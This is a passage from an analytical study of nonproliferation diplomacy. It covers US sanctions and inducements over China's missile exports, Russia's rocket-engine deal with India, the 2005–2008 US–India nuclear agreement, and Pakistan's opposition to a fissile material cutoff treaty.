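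Medeiros thinks these early bargains worked because Washington asked for little and the Chinese army wanted American military equipment. After the Tiananmen crackdown of June 1989, the United States stopped arms sales and satellite launches, and missile talks almost ended. In December, after China repeated its promise about the Middle East, President Bush allowed the export of three satellites. Australia had been lobbying for this, so it is unclear how much the Chinese promise influenced his decision.

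### Sanctions and pledges, 1991–2002

| Period | What Washington withheld | What China promised | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 to February 1992 | Satellites, fast computers, and listed items for two companies | To observe the regime's guidelines and parameters | China cancelled the M-9 sale to Syria but shipped M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992 |
| August 1993 to October 1994 | Certain high-technology goods for ten organisations | On 4 October 1994, to export no ground-to-ground missile able to carry 500 kg for 300 km | Sales of complete missiles stopped, but sales of parts and production equipment continued |
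| February to November 2000 | New satellite licences, with a threat of wider sanctions | On 21 November 2000, to help no country build such missiles and to publish export rules | In 2001 American officials accused a Chinese company of supplying Pakistan again |
| From September 2001 | Satellite licences, and trade with that company | No new pledge, but China published missile export regulations in August 2002 | The regime's members did not admit China in October 2004 |

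The United States and China disagreed over whether the regime covered the M-11. China advertised the missile as able to carry 800 kilograms for 290 kilometres, just short of the regime's 300-kilometre threshold. But a missile flies further with a lighter load, and the M-11 would pass 300 kilometres with 500 kilograms, so the United States counted it as a controlled missile.

Secretary of State James Baker thought he had secured China's promise to observe the regime's guidelines in Beijing in November 1991. He announced that the promise covered the M-11 missile, but China stated only that it "may consider" observing the guidelines. President Bush had to ask Premier Li Peng in person for a letter, which arrived in February 1992, and the United States then lifted the sanctions. Baker later admitted that the promise had probably not covered the M-11.

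For several months China held back the missiles Pakistan had ordered. Then in September 1992 Bush, who was far behind in his re-election campaign, agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters for $5.8 billion. Beijing regarded the sale as a clear breach of the United States' 1982 promise to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. According to a former head of the CIA's non-proliferation centre, China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan that November. Medeiros thinks the delivery was probably retaliation. The timing supports him, although China had signed the contract earlier and might have delivered the missiles anyway.

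President Bill Clinton imposed sanctions in August 1993, but only for missile parts. The CIA believed that China had also sent Pakistan complete missiles, which would have required heavier penalties, but the State Department thought the evidence was insufficient. That summer American ships and aircraft also shadowed a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, which the CIA wrongly believed was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors in Saudi Arabia found none. The United States did not apologise, and Chinese officials who had tended to trust American intelligence came to trust it less.

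Within a month of imposing the sanctions, Washington offered to waive them in return for a firmer promise, but China declined to talk. Clinton then approved the sale of a supercomputer to China and exempted commercial satellites from the sanctions. Talks resumed in January 1994 but made no progress until after June, when Clinton stopped making China's normal trade status depend on its treatment of dissidents. China then proposed a settlement itself. This order of events suggests that Chinese leaders cared more about the threat to their trade and domestic authority than about the sanctions.

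In the joint statement of 4 October 1994, China agreed to judge missiles by what they were "inherently capable" of, not by what their makers advertised. This should have settled whether the regime covered the M-11. But Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, pointed out that Chinese officials still avoided naming the missile, and warned that China might resume sales of M-11 components if it disliked American actions on Taiwan.

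China stopped selling complete missiles of this class, but in 1995 a Chinese vice foreign minister told the Americans that his government had accepted the regime's guidelines and parameters but not its annex, the list of controlled equipment and materials. On that reading, Chinese companies could sell almost everything needed to make a missile.

A 1997 Pentagon report confirmed that China was central to building a missile factory in Pakistan, and American press reports said China had supplied the blueprints and much of the equipment. Iran reportedly received machine tools, special steel and gyroscopes from China for a missile with a range of 180 kilometres. The regime did not cover missiles with such a short range, but the same equipment could help with larger ones. In February 2001 the CIA called Chinese help to Pakistan "substantial" and said Pakistan still needed it to develop the Shaheen-II,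 a medium-range missile.

Most of this evidence comes from American intelligence, which had been wrong about the *Yinhe*. But Chinese officials partly confirmed it in 2000, when they told American negotiators that they had helped Pakistan in 1998 and 1999 only with missiles that could not carry nuclear weapons, and gave the M-11 as an example. This contradicted the standard China had accepted in 1994.

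China made its most generous missile concession when relations were warm. Before Jiang Zemin visited Washington in 1997, China agreed to stop selling Iran two kinds of anti-ship cruise missile, after delivering about 150 of the 400 on order. The regime did not cover such short-range weapons, and China's army and arms industry objected to the concession. In exchange, Clinton privately assured Jiang that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, and he said so publicly in China in 1998. At the 1998 summit, China also promised to prevent exports that could help Indian or Pakistani nuclear missile programs. Relations worsened in 1999, and in May NATO aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China then suspended almost all non-proliferation talks until July 2000.

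China's pledge of 21 November 2000 filled gaps in its earlier ones. It covered help with missile development, and China promised to publish a list of items that would need an export licence. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) reported that, in return, the United States waived penalties for past Chinese transfers and resumed licensing satellites for launch in China. Washington punished the Pakistani and Iranian recipients instead, but they lost little because both countries were already under sanctions. Congress had just granted China permanent normal trade relations, and a senator was trying to legislate new missile sanctions. Kenneth Lieberthal, Clinton's senior adviser on Asia, said Beijing wanted a good relationship with whoever won that month's presidential election.

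The deal lasted less than a year. When Washington complained of new shipments to Pakistan, China said its promise did not apply to contracts signed before November 2000. On 1 September 2001 the United States imposed sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation and again stopped licensing satellites for Chinese rockets. China nevertheless published its missile export regulations in August 2002, with a control list similar to the regime's. Jiang was due to visit President George W. Bush in Texas two months later. As with the nuclear rules of 1997, the coming summit explains the timing better than the withheld technology does.

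### The complaint about who wrote the rules

Chinese officials objected to the regime itself as well as to the American sanctions. Hua Di, a former Chinese missile engineer, said in 1991 that it was unfair to hold China to rules that Western governments had negotiated in secret from 1983. Chinese institutes had begun developing missiles for export in 1984 without knowing about the talks. A Chinese embassy spokesman repeated the objection in 2000 when explaining why China saw no rush to join the regime.

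Wolfsthal doubts that a seat at the talks would have changed China's behaviour. The regime's founders took the 300-kilometre range from the Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile, and the 500-kilogram payload from an estimate of how light a new nuclear state could make its first weapon. China's presence would not have altered either figure. Other countries that had no part in writing the rules later joined the regime and followed them. In 1991 China promised to observe the guidelines, knowing that the Americans thought they covered the M-11, and delivered the missiles anyway.

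China eventually supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had no part in drafting. This also weakens the complaint that it had no part in drafting the missile regime. But the treaty let China keep its nuclear weapons, while the regime offered it no comparable privilege and restricted the kind of weapon its industry could sell most competitively.

China had a stronger argument about aircraft. A modern strike aircraft can deliver a nuclear bomb farther and more accurately than an M-11 missile can, but the regime did not cover manned aircraft, and the United States sold more of them than any other country. Wolfsthal accepted that this was a double standard and proposed that Washington restrict sales of advanced aircraft to Asia in return for a firm Chinese promise on missiles. The talks on conventional arms sales among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council were a suitable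 forum, but China walked out of them over the F-16s.

### Russia and the engines for India

Russia accepted the regime much faster than China did. In January 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India liquid hydrogen and oxygen engines for a satellite launcher, along with the technology to make them. The United States said the sale broke the regime's rules, and in May 1992 it imposed two-year sanctions on Glavkosmos and the Indian space agency.

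Russian and Indian officials replied that cryogenic engines are poorly suited to weapons, because crews must load the extremely cold fuel shortly before launch. This objection had merit. The officials also suspected a commercial motive, since American and French companies had wanted the contract too. But the regime's rules are based on what a rocket can do, whatever its stated purpose, and members may never export the means of producing a large rocket stage.

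In July 1993 Russia agreed to sell India finished engines but not the technology to produce them. On 2 September Vice-President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed agreements that brought Russia into the space station project and let Russian rockets launch a limited number of Western satellites. Russia also undertook to follow the regime's export rules. The Russian space industry had lost most of its state funding, and NASA was to pay Russia $400 million over four years for work connected with Mir and its successor. Russia joined the regime in 1995, and India later built its own engine.

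Russia received a long-term place in the prestigious International Space Station project and membership in the regime, in exchange for changing its rocket-engine contract with India and accepting the regime's export controls. China received permission to launch American satellites, which Washington could withdraw whenever a new dispute arose. Moscow therefore had more to lose by breaking its bargain. But the comparison cannot show how much the offer itself mattered, because Boris Yeltsin's government also wanted to join Western institutions and had no dispute comparable to Taiwan, which China linked to its missile exports.

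Russia still faced American penalties and delays after it joined the regime. In July 1998 the United States imposed sanctions on seven Russian organisations suspected of helping Iran's missile programme. That year the State Department also held up Sea Launch, a joint venture to launch satellites from a platform in the Pacific, and fined Boeing $10 million over technology it had passed to Russian and Ukrainian partners. Zaborsky, in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, takes these actions as a sign that Washington sorts members into more and less trusted groups. He adds that Brazil joined hoping for help with its space launcher, but the United States pressed it to curb the project. China therefore could not have assumed that membership would bring it much technology.

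### Why China conceded more on nuclear exports

Medeiros's main conclusion is that American pressure and inducements changed China's nuclear exports more than its missile exports. He compares the two cases by asking whether Chinese officials accepted the rule, whether the government could enforce it, and whether it suited China's other foreign policy aims.

Wolfsthal gives the most weight to whether China accepted the rule against spreading missiles. By the early 1990s, many Chinese officials believed that the spread of nuclear weapons was bad for China, but few thought the same about missiles. They generally regarded missiles as ordinary weapons unless they carried nuclear, chemical or biological warheads. Sha Zukang, China's leading arms control diplomat, called a missile "a rather innocent sort of weapon". Wolfsthal's explanation is that China had lived within range of other countries'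 missiles for years and, unlike the United States, which had troops stationed in distant regions, had no plans to send forces there. A few more states with missiles therefore hardly threatened it.

The companies that sold missiles were also harder to control. Until 1989 no body above the ministries reviewed Chinese arms exports, and the small committee created that year had its office in General Staff headquarters. The General Staff owned Poly Technologies, which Deng's son-in-law ran for years. The Foreign Ministry was making promises to Washington on behalf of people with more influence than its diplomats had.

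China's missile commitments conflicted with its other aims mostly over Pakistan and Taiwan. Pakistan was an old partner and a counterweight to India. After 1992, Chinese officials, especially in the army, treated missile exports as a response to American arms sales to Taiwan. Medeiros argues that the United States unintentionally encouraged this. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China had obligations to well over a hundred countries, but it made its missile promises only to Washington and came to treat them as part of that relationship. He reports that American delegations often consisted of arms control specialists who had no authority to discuss Taiwan, although their Chinese counterparts kept raising it.

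His explanation is persuasive, but it doesn't settle how much of the restraint China did show was due to American pressure. Complete missiles were also becoming harder to sell. The end of the Iran–Iraq war in 1988 reduced demand, cheap Russian weapons flooded the market, and the Chinese army's companies found easier profits in property and hotels. China did give up one definite order under pressure, the M-9s for Syria, for which it had already received a down payment. Medeiros dates that decision to the settlement of November 1991, which makes it the clearest success for the sanctions.

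### Missile defence and the turn against arms control

Medeiros also concluded that American missile defence had pushed China away from arms control. In the 1990s the United States developed a national system against long-range missiles, as well as smaller "theatre" systems that it might sell to Taiwan or build with Japan.

The national system worried China because China's long-range force was so small. It had about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland, kept in fixed silos without fuel or warheads. If the United States built 100 interceptors and fired four at each incoming missile, it would need only 80 to engage the whole Chinese force, and fewer if an American first strike had already destroyed some missiles in their silos. The theatre systems were a more immediate concern because they threatened the short-range missiles that China relied on to deter Taiwan from declaring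 independence, as China's air force and navy were too weak to be sure of controlling the Taiwan Strait.

Medeiros found that Chinese specialists who had come to see benefits in treaties now doubted them. Sha asked whether the United States meant to "negotiate treaties only for others" while abandoning the ABM Treaty itself. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002. China also backed away from some of its missile promises and lost interest in new multilateral agreements. At the UN disarmament conference in Geneva, it refused to begin talks on banning the production of bomb material unless members also agreed to negotiate about weapons in space. China had stopped producing bomb material by the early 1990s, but a permanent ban would have limited how many warheads it could add to overcome a missile defence.

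Medeiros (2001), in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus*, reported that China had by then implicitly linked its position on the missile regime to American plans for Taiwan's defence. In 1998, American officials had offered not to sell Taiwan the more advanced theatre missile defence systems if China ended missile cooperation with Iran. China wanted a ban on all missile defence cooperation with the island, and the talks failed.

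The case that US missile defence plans changed China's behaviour is weaker for exports than for treaties. Chinese companies increased their help to Pakistan in late 1998, after India's nuclear tests that May and before Clinton signed the 1999 law committing the United States to a national missile defence. The 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade explains why talks stopped. Medeiros concedes that missile defence was not always sufficient to cause the changes he describes, and that in some cases it deepened existing doubts. China remained committed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the chemical weapons ban.

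The dispute over missile defence also did not keep China from making its pledge of November 2000, though Clinton had postponed a decision on deployment less than three months earlier. China's behaviour in Geneva is better evidence, because it concerned limits on China's own arsenal, which China had a strong reason to resist. The Soviet Union had behaved similarly in the mid-1980s, when it refused to cut its missiles unless the United States limited its defences.

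China had opposed Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative too, but quietly. Medeiros explains that Beijing saw the programme as aimed at Moscow and did not want to endanger its own access to American technology. By the late 1990s both reasons for restraint had weakened.

### What the satellite launches bought

American officials used satellite launches as a reward or a penalty in every round of this dispute. In 1988 the launches helped to win a vague promise about the Middle East. In 1991 the loss of satellites and China's wish to end its isolation after Tiananmen helped to produce its first commitment to the regime's guidelines. In 2000 renewed licences were part of what China received for a more precise pledge. But the 1993 exemption for satellites led China to resume talks without changing its position, as Wolfsthal also found. In April 1998 China rejected an offer of more launches and American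 support for its membership in return for strict controls on missile exports.

The sums involved help explain these modest results. In January 1995 the United States agreed that China could launch 15 American-built satellites into high orbit by the end of 2001. At $30 million each, the launches would have earned China $450 million, less than a sixth of what the Saudi missiles brought in. The money also went to China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which marketed the launches but was only one of several companies in the missile trade. When the United States stopped the launches in 2001 over sales by a metallurgical equipment company, Great Wall was the one that lost business.

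Rewarding China with satellite launches also carried a risk for the United States, because Chinese satellite launchers share their boosters with Chinese intercontinental missiles. After launch failures in 1992, 1995 and 1996 destroyed American-built satellites, the manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, took part in the investigations. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a 2003 report on satellite exports, notes that China then reported 28 successful launches in a row. Loral said that a bad solder joint had caused the 1996 explosion and that Chinese engineers had identified it themselves. At least three classified American studies reportedly concluded that the companies' help had harmed national security. Loral later settled for $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing for $32 million.

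This scandal helped turn Congress against the launches. In 1998 Congress passed a law that returned control of satellite licences to the State Department from March 1999, and in February 2000 the administration stopped processing applications for launches in China. China's last commercial launch of that period took place in 2000. Chinese leaders had reason to doubt that keeping their missile promises would save the trade, because American politics could end it for other reasons. The ban of September 2001 then stopped new licences.

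Washington kept imposing sanctions after it no longer had launches to withhold. By October 2004 it had sanctioned China ten times, including three times in 2003. Zaborsky points out that most of the sanctioned companies did no business with American partners and so lost very little. He wanted to bring China into the space station project, as Clinton had done with Russia, so that China would again have something to lose. American officials replied that Chinese technology was not mature enough. Zaborsky suspects they were more worried about the military uses of China's space programme.

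Washington probably lost some influence when the launches ended, but less than Zaborsky implies. Medeiros judges that economic offers could do little after 1992, because the missile dispute had become an argument about Taiwan and American power. China turned down more launches in 1998, which supports his view.

Washington's one remaining incentive was membership of the regime itself, and China applied in 2004. It had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group that May, although it insisted on completing a reactor deal with Pakistan that the group's rules would otherwise have forbidden. In September the United States sanctioned eight Chinese companies, one of them explicitly for missile sales. The missile regime's 34 members met in Seoul from 6 to 8 October but could not reach the consensus needed to admit China. *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (Arms Control Today, 2004) quotes an American official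 as saying that the Chinese were "not there yet."

Zaborsky had argued that admitting China would make its programmes more open and prevent backsliding. But the regime decides by consensus, so if China had read the rules as narrowly as it had read all its missile promises since 1988, it could have blocked any attempt to tighten them.

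## India and Pakistan under nuclear supplier controls

India and Pakistan armed against each other, and India also armed against China. Neither was a rival of the United States as the Soviet Union was, since neither threatened American territory and Washington had no missile treaty to negotiate with either of them. Pakistan was an American ally for much of the Cold War, and India, which joined neither bloc, bought its first power reactors from American firms. Their case matters here because suppliers withheld nuclear technology from India for about thirty years and then released it in a negotiated exchange, the longest denial to end that way. Pakistan received no such offer, and its reaction shows how releasing technology to one state can affect its neighbour's willingness to accept arms limits.

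### The 1974 test and the fuel for Tarapur

From the mid-1950s the United States helped India's nuclear programme generously. American firms built two power reactors at Tarapur. The US government supplied heavy water for the CIRUS research reactor and let Indian scientists study in its laboratories. In *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a report for the US Congress, Kerr (2011) notes that the 1963 agreement covering Tarapur was unusual because it guaranteed the fuel supply.

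India decided against joining the NPT in 1968, while this help continued, so denial cannot have caused that refusal. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later, and Indian leaders had sought a foreign security guarantee without success. The treaty would have required India to forgo nuclear weapons while allowing China to keep them.

In May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful underground nuclear explosion, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. Washington had already told New Delhi that their agreement ruled out all nuclear explosions. Canada, which had supplied the reactor, ended its nuclear help, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Congress then passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which Squassoni (2008) describes as aiming to tighten the criteria for nuclear cooperation and reshape the fuel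 cycle. Buyers without a recognised arsenal now had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear plants, known as "full-scope" safeguards, and would lose American supplies if they exploded a device.

The new policy conflicted with the American promise to supply fuel for Tarapur. In March 1978, Prime Minister Morarji Desai reminded MPs that the United States had agreed to supply all of the plant's enriched uranium (Parliament of India, 1978). One consignment was already late because Congress had been debating the bill, although President Carter had promised the Indian parliament in January that the fuel would come. When the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license further exports, Carter overrode it for two shipments. The House of Representatives voted to stop him, but a similar motion failed in the Senate by 46 votes to 48. The shipments ended after 1980.

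France took over the fuel supply until the mid-1990s, followed by China, which did not yet belong to the NSG, and then Russia. The United States had sent finished fuel rods, but France sent uranium as a gas, so India learned to turn it into powder, pellets and rods at a plant in Hyderabad. Business India (1993) called this a major advance in the country's ability to make fuel.

The United States had little leverage over India beyond Tarapur. *U.S.-India safeguards dispute*, an article written at the time, counted 15 major Indian nuclear facilities, built or under construction. The United States had supplied one of them, and 12 were outside international safeguards. India said it would consider cooperating if the superpowers first negotiated a complete test ban, put their own plants under full-scope safeguards and moved seriously towards disarmament. Neither superpower was likely to do this,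 so India risked almost nothing by making the offer.

### Reactors, rocket engines and supercomputers

Desai also told MPs that none of India's other power reactors needed enriched uranium. They followed a Canadian design that runs on natural uranium, and Indian engineers kept building them after Canada withdrew. By 2006 the country had 22 power reactors operating or under construction, 16 of them Indian-built.

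India built its own reactors, but nuclear power provided just 2.7 per cent of its generating capacity, and the country had little uranium of its own. From 1992, when the NSG adopted the American rule on full-scope safeguards, India could not buy uranium on the world market for its home-built reactors. By 2008 some were running below capacity for lack of fuel. Denial had not stopped India from building reactors, but it had made them hard to run, and the fuel shortage later gave suppliers bargaining power.

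The time India needed to replace other technologies varied. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell India one of the stronger Cray supercomputers and offered a weaker model for weather forecasting. India set up a research centre in 1988 and had built its own supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, by 1991, largely because it could link many ordinary processors together. Rocket engines took much longer. Under Russia's 1993 settlement with Washington, India got finished engines but not the means to make them, and no Indian-built one flew successfully until January 2014.

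Technology denial did not push India straight into making weapons. *India's Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* stresses that India did very little with its bomb capability between the 1974 test and the start of its guided missile programme in 1983. This restraint did not result from any treaty, and India accepted no limits during this first decade of denial.

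### Why India refused the test ban and tested in 1998

India's first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954. India later joined the United States in sponsoring a UN resolution in favour of talks on a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and it took part when serious talks began forty years after Nehru's call. Outlook India's *The Pralay Mythology* published a discussion in which one speaker recalled that India "had no intention of going along" with the treaty. He said the foreign secretary of the day had expected no text for at least a decade. If his memory is right, Indian officials supported the ban assuming they would not soon have to sign it.

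India rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty when the text was ready in 1996, citing national security as a reason for the first time. The negotiators then made the treaty's entry into force depend on 44 named states, including India. Indian officials resented this as coercion. In 1995, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had extended that treaty indefinitely, so five states could keep their nuclear weapons permanently. India tested five devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed with its own tests on 28 and 30 May.

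Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee and soon afterwards foreign minister, defended India's nuclear tests in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998). He argued that only Africa and southern Asia lacked nuclear protection, which the rest of the world had through its own weapons or an alliance. The five recognised powers had carried out more than 2,000 tests before proposing to ban them. He asked why deterrence, if it worked for the West, should not work for India. India could have accepted an untested nuclear option, he wrote, but only in a world that had not given nuclear weapons permanent legal standing.

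Singh wrote the essay to justify a decision his government had just taken, so it is better evidence of how India argued than of why it tested. Still, it is telling that he complained about the NPT, the test ban and China's help to Pakistan's bomb but did not mention Tarapur, the NSG or any technology that suppliers had refused India. His complaint about supply was that Washington had been too lenient with China and had let technology reach Pakistan as a result.

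Other observers saw less principle in the decision. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributed the tests to a new consensus that India needed the weapons for its security, and to a public desire for recognition. A critic in the magazine Himal Southasian answered the argument about unequal rules by saying that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier, because relations with China and other neighbours had improved. The unequal rules had also existed since 1968. They can explain why India would not sign, but the test ban better explains the date, since a ban in force would have greatly increased the diplomatic damage to India from any later test.

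India became more willing to accept arms limits as soon as its 1998 nuclear tests were over. It declared a voluntary moratorium on further explosions, said it might make the moratorium legally binding, and agreed to join talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material. Like China in 1996, India offered restraint only after a last round of tests, although it never signed the test ban treaty as China did.

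### The exchange of 2005–2008

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek to reopen civil nuclear trade with India. Reopening it took three years and several approvals. Congress changed American law in December 2006, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved an inspection agreement in August 2008, and the NSG exempted India from its full-scope rule that September. The US-India agreement came into force on 6 December 2008.

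| Subject | What India undertook | What India kept free |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Safeguards on 14 of 22 by 2014 (six already had them) | Eight home-built reactors, and any future reactor India chose to call military |
| Other plants | Safeguards on some fuel plants | Breeder reactors, uranium enrichment, nearly all reprocessing, and the reactors that made plutonium for weapons |
| Testing | To continue its voluntary moratorium | The right to test, since it did not sign the test ban |
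| Bomb material | To support talks on a treaty ending production | Its own production until such a treaty existed |
| Exports | Not to spread enrichment or reprocessing technology, and to follow the NSG's and MTCR's guidelines | Little, though its policy was already close to this |

India decided for itself which nuclear plants were civilian and which were military. It kept some facilities off the civilian list merely because they were on a strategically important site, and its "military" power reactors kept supplying the public grid. The head of its Atomic Energy Commission said that India would call a plant civilian only if it benefited from foreign cooperation. India's inspection agreement mentioned unspecified "corrective measures" that India might take if foreign fuel supplies stopped. The director of the International Atomic Energy Agency replied that the agreement's ordinary termination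 clauses overrode this language.

Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland, all members of the NSG, proposed amendments to make the terms stricter, and some governments asked for a clause that would end trade automatically if India tested. The final text had no such clause. New Zealand declared that a test would make the exemption void, but the group would have to agree by consensus to end trade with India. Some governments said that a statement by India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, on 5 September had persuaded them to accept the exemption. Kerr found no new commitment in it. On 4 September, a spokesman for India's governing party had said that the country was ready to test "a hundred times" if its interests required it.

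### What India gave up

Critics thought Washington had got too little in return for the exemption. Three former American officials and negotiators, Fred McGoldrick, Harold Bengelsdorf and Lawrence Scheinman, called India's non-proliferation concessions "largely symbolic". Robert Einhorn, another former official, told Congress that several of the promises only repeated existing positions. The Indian embassy said much the same about all of them except the safeguards.

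Their more serious objection concerned uranium. If India could import fuel for its civilian reactors, it could save its scarce domestic uranium for bombs. In December 2005, K. Subrahmanyam, one of India's leading strategists, advised the government to do this by classifying as many reactors as possible as civilian. Mian and Nayyar estimated in *Playing the Nuclear Game* that the unsafeguarded power reactors could then make up to 200 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 40 bombs, if India could reprocess spent fuel and refuel the reactors fast enough.

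The Bush administration answered that thirty years of denial had not worked, that India had been careful with its own exports, and that India would be more useful to the supplier regimes as an ally than as a target. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, favoured bringing more plants under inspection and thought the deal gave India no new legal status. The administration also argued that India already had enough uranium to enlarge its arsenal if it wished. Kerr rejected this argument because it ignored the fact that reactors and bombs competed for the same uranium, and he was right about that competition.

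The arsenal has nevertheless grown slowly. SIPRI estimates in its latest yearbook that India had about 190 warheads at the start of 2026, according to Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). The worst forecast, of 40 bombs a year, has not come true. At that rate, India could have added more than 600 since the exemption. However, its plutonium stocks are secret and may be much larger than the number of warheads suggests.

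India's safeguards on eight more reactors had some value as a limit because those reactors can no longer supply plutonium for weapons, though India kept the material they had already produced outside inspection. Everything else it conceded was an export pledge, a promise to support talks or a moratorium that it could end at will. After thirty years of technology denial, India accepted no ceiling on its warheads, its missiles or its production of bomb material.

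Washington might have obtained more from India, which was suffering from a fuel shortage that only the suppliers could relieve. Robert Joseph, the American official in charge of non-proliferation policy, said in 2005 that the United States still wanted India to curtail its production of bomb material but would "not insist on it" for this agreement. The administration wanted India as a partner, which Mian and Nayyar link to American plans for containing China.

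India would probably have rejected a stiffer demand, given its domestic politics. Manmohan Singh told parliament in 2006 that India would not accept a moratorium on production. In July 2008, the Communist and other left-wing parties whose votes had kept his coalition in power withdrew their support over the existing deal, because they thought it tied India to Washington. His government only narrowly survived the confidence vote that followed. The main opposition party, whose government had carried out the 1998 tests, said it would renegotiate the deal.

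The United States had opened India's nuclear market to foreign suppliers, but by early 2011 American firms had sold India no reactors, partly because a 2010 Indian law made suppliers liable for accidents. India had by then signed fuel and reactor agreements with France, Russia and others.

### From denied state to member

India next sought to join the supplier regimes. It had promised in 2008 to follow the NSG's and MTCR's guidelines, although it disliked accepting rules it could not vote to change. In November 2010 President Obama backed its membership of all four main regimes. India joined the MTCR in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials, in 2018. SIPRI counts India among the states that had distrusted the regimes as obstacles to technology but later wanted to join them.

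The NSG has still not admitted India, which applied in 2016. Pakistan applied within days of India. China leads the opposition to India and argues that members should belong to the NPT. One objection is enough to keep a state out, so India, once inside, could block Pakistan. India can already buy reactors and fuel under the 2008 exemption, and it now mainly lacks a vote and the status that goes with it.

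Joining these regimes committed India to controlling its exports but did not limit India's own missiles. India now also argues for supplier controls. In October 2026, its delegation at the United Nations asked governments to keep sensitive technology with military uses away from countries like Pakistan (IANS, *India urges nations to prevent countries like Pakistan from acquiring weaponisable sensitive*, 2026). Its position on its own weapons had hardly changed since the 1980s. That same month, India again called for universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable disarmament (Times of Oman, *India calls for legally binding framework for nuclear disarmament at UN*, 2026).

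### Pakistan and the treaty on bomb material

Since 1993, governments have discussed a Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty, which would end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons. They have tried to negotiate it at the 65-state Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The conference works by consensus, and Pakistan, largely alone, has kept the talks from starting since 2009.

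In February 2010, Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, explained why his country opposed a treaty that would ban only future production of fissile material, according to UN Geneva's *Secretary-General of the Conference Urges All Countries to Show Flexibility* (2010). He argued that imported uranium would let India keep its own for weapons, and that India might also divert some of the imports because safeguards were not foolproof. He said both would widen India's lead in stocks, which the treaty would then make permanent. He blamed the deadlock on states that had "violated their own national and international commitments" by trading with India. India's ambassador called the speech unhelpful and its charges baseless. In January 2011, after Obama had supported India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, Akram announced that Pakistan's opposition had "further strengthened", according to the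 International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan to block progress at the CD* (2011).

The first of these arguments is sound, and American critics of the deal had already made it. But Pakistan's main objection is much older than the exemption. In the mid-1990s Pakistan delayed the talks by insisting that they cover existing stocks. In 1998, when it agreed under American pressure to negotiate, its ambassador said that it could not "agree to freeze inequality". Pakistan was already making the same complaint about unequal stocks when India could not buy uranium freely.

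The timing is another reason to doubt that the grievance explains Pakistan's refusal. The NSG exempted India in September 2008, and in May 2009 Pakistan let the Conference adopt a programme that included the treaty. Pakistan then raised procedural demands and in 2010 refused outright. Akram said Pakistan had hoped Obama would restrain nuclear trade with India. If so, the exemption alone had not been enough to make Pakistan refuse.

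Pakistan's military needs explain more of its conduct than supplier controls do. In October 1998 its foreign minister said there was no harm in signing a fissile material cutoff treaty because scientists had told the government it had enough enriched uranium for a balance with India. By 2010 the army wanted lighter warheads that use plutonium, and Pakistan was building two new reactors at Khushab to produce it. Mian and Nayyar expected Pakistan's stock of fissile material to grow.

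| | 2009 | 2020 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | About 2,000 kg | Over 2,500 kg |
| Weapons plutonium | About 100 kg | About 450 kg |
| Enough for | About 100 simple bombs | About 190 simple bombs |

A treaty in 2010 would have stopped this expansion just as the money already spent on it was about to produce results. India had around 700 kilograms of weapons plutonium in 2009, enough for about 140 bombs, so the two countries' stocks were close in size. Pakistan's larger figure for the gap depends on counting almost seven tonnes of plutonium that India had separated from power-reactor fuel. India said this plutonium was for breeder reactors, but it could make perhaps 700 cruder bombs, and no inspectors monitor it. Pakistan's generals had reason to worry about this plutonium and about India's military budget, which was more than eight times theirs.

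Some former Pakistani officials proposed that Pakistan allow talks on a fissile material treaty in return for an exemption from nuclear supplier rules like India's. American officials had said the Indian case was unique, and no such deal followed. An exemption would have given Pakistan reactors, fuel and equal treatment, but it would not have reduced India's stock of fissile material. The proposal suggests that these former officials cared about status as well as security, or that they saw Pakistan's veto over the talks as something to trade for concessions. The veto also helped states that disliked the treaty but preferred not to say so. In 1999 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told President Clinton privately that Israel would never sign it.

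On this evidence, the exemption did not create Pakistan's resistance but probably hardened it, because it gave the army a respectable argument and removed a constraint on India that Pakistan had counted on. The suppliers had rewarded India without limiting its production of fissile material for weapons, and any Pakistani government that signed a cut-off would have had to explain why it was accepting tighter limits than India had.

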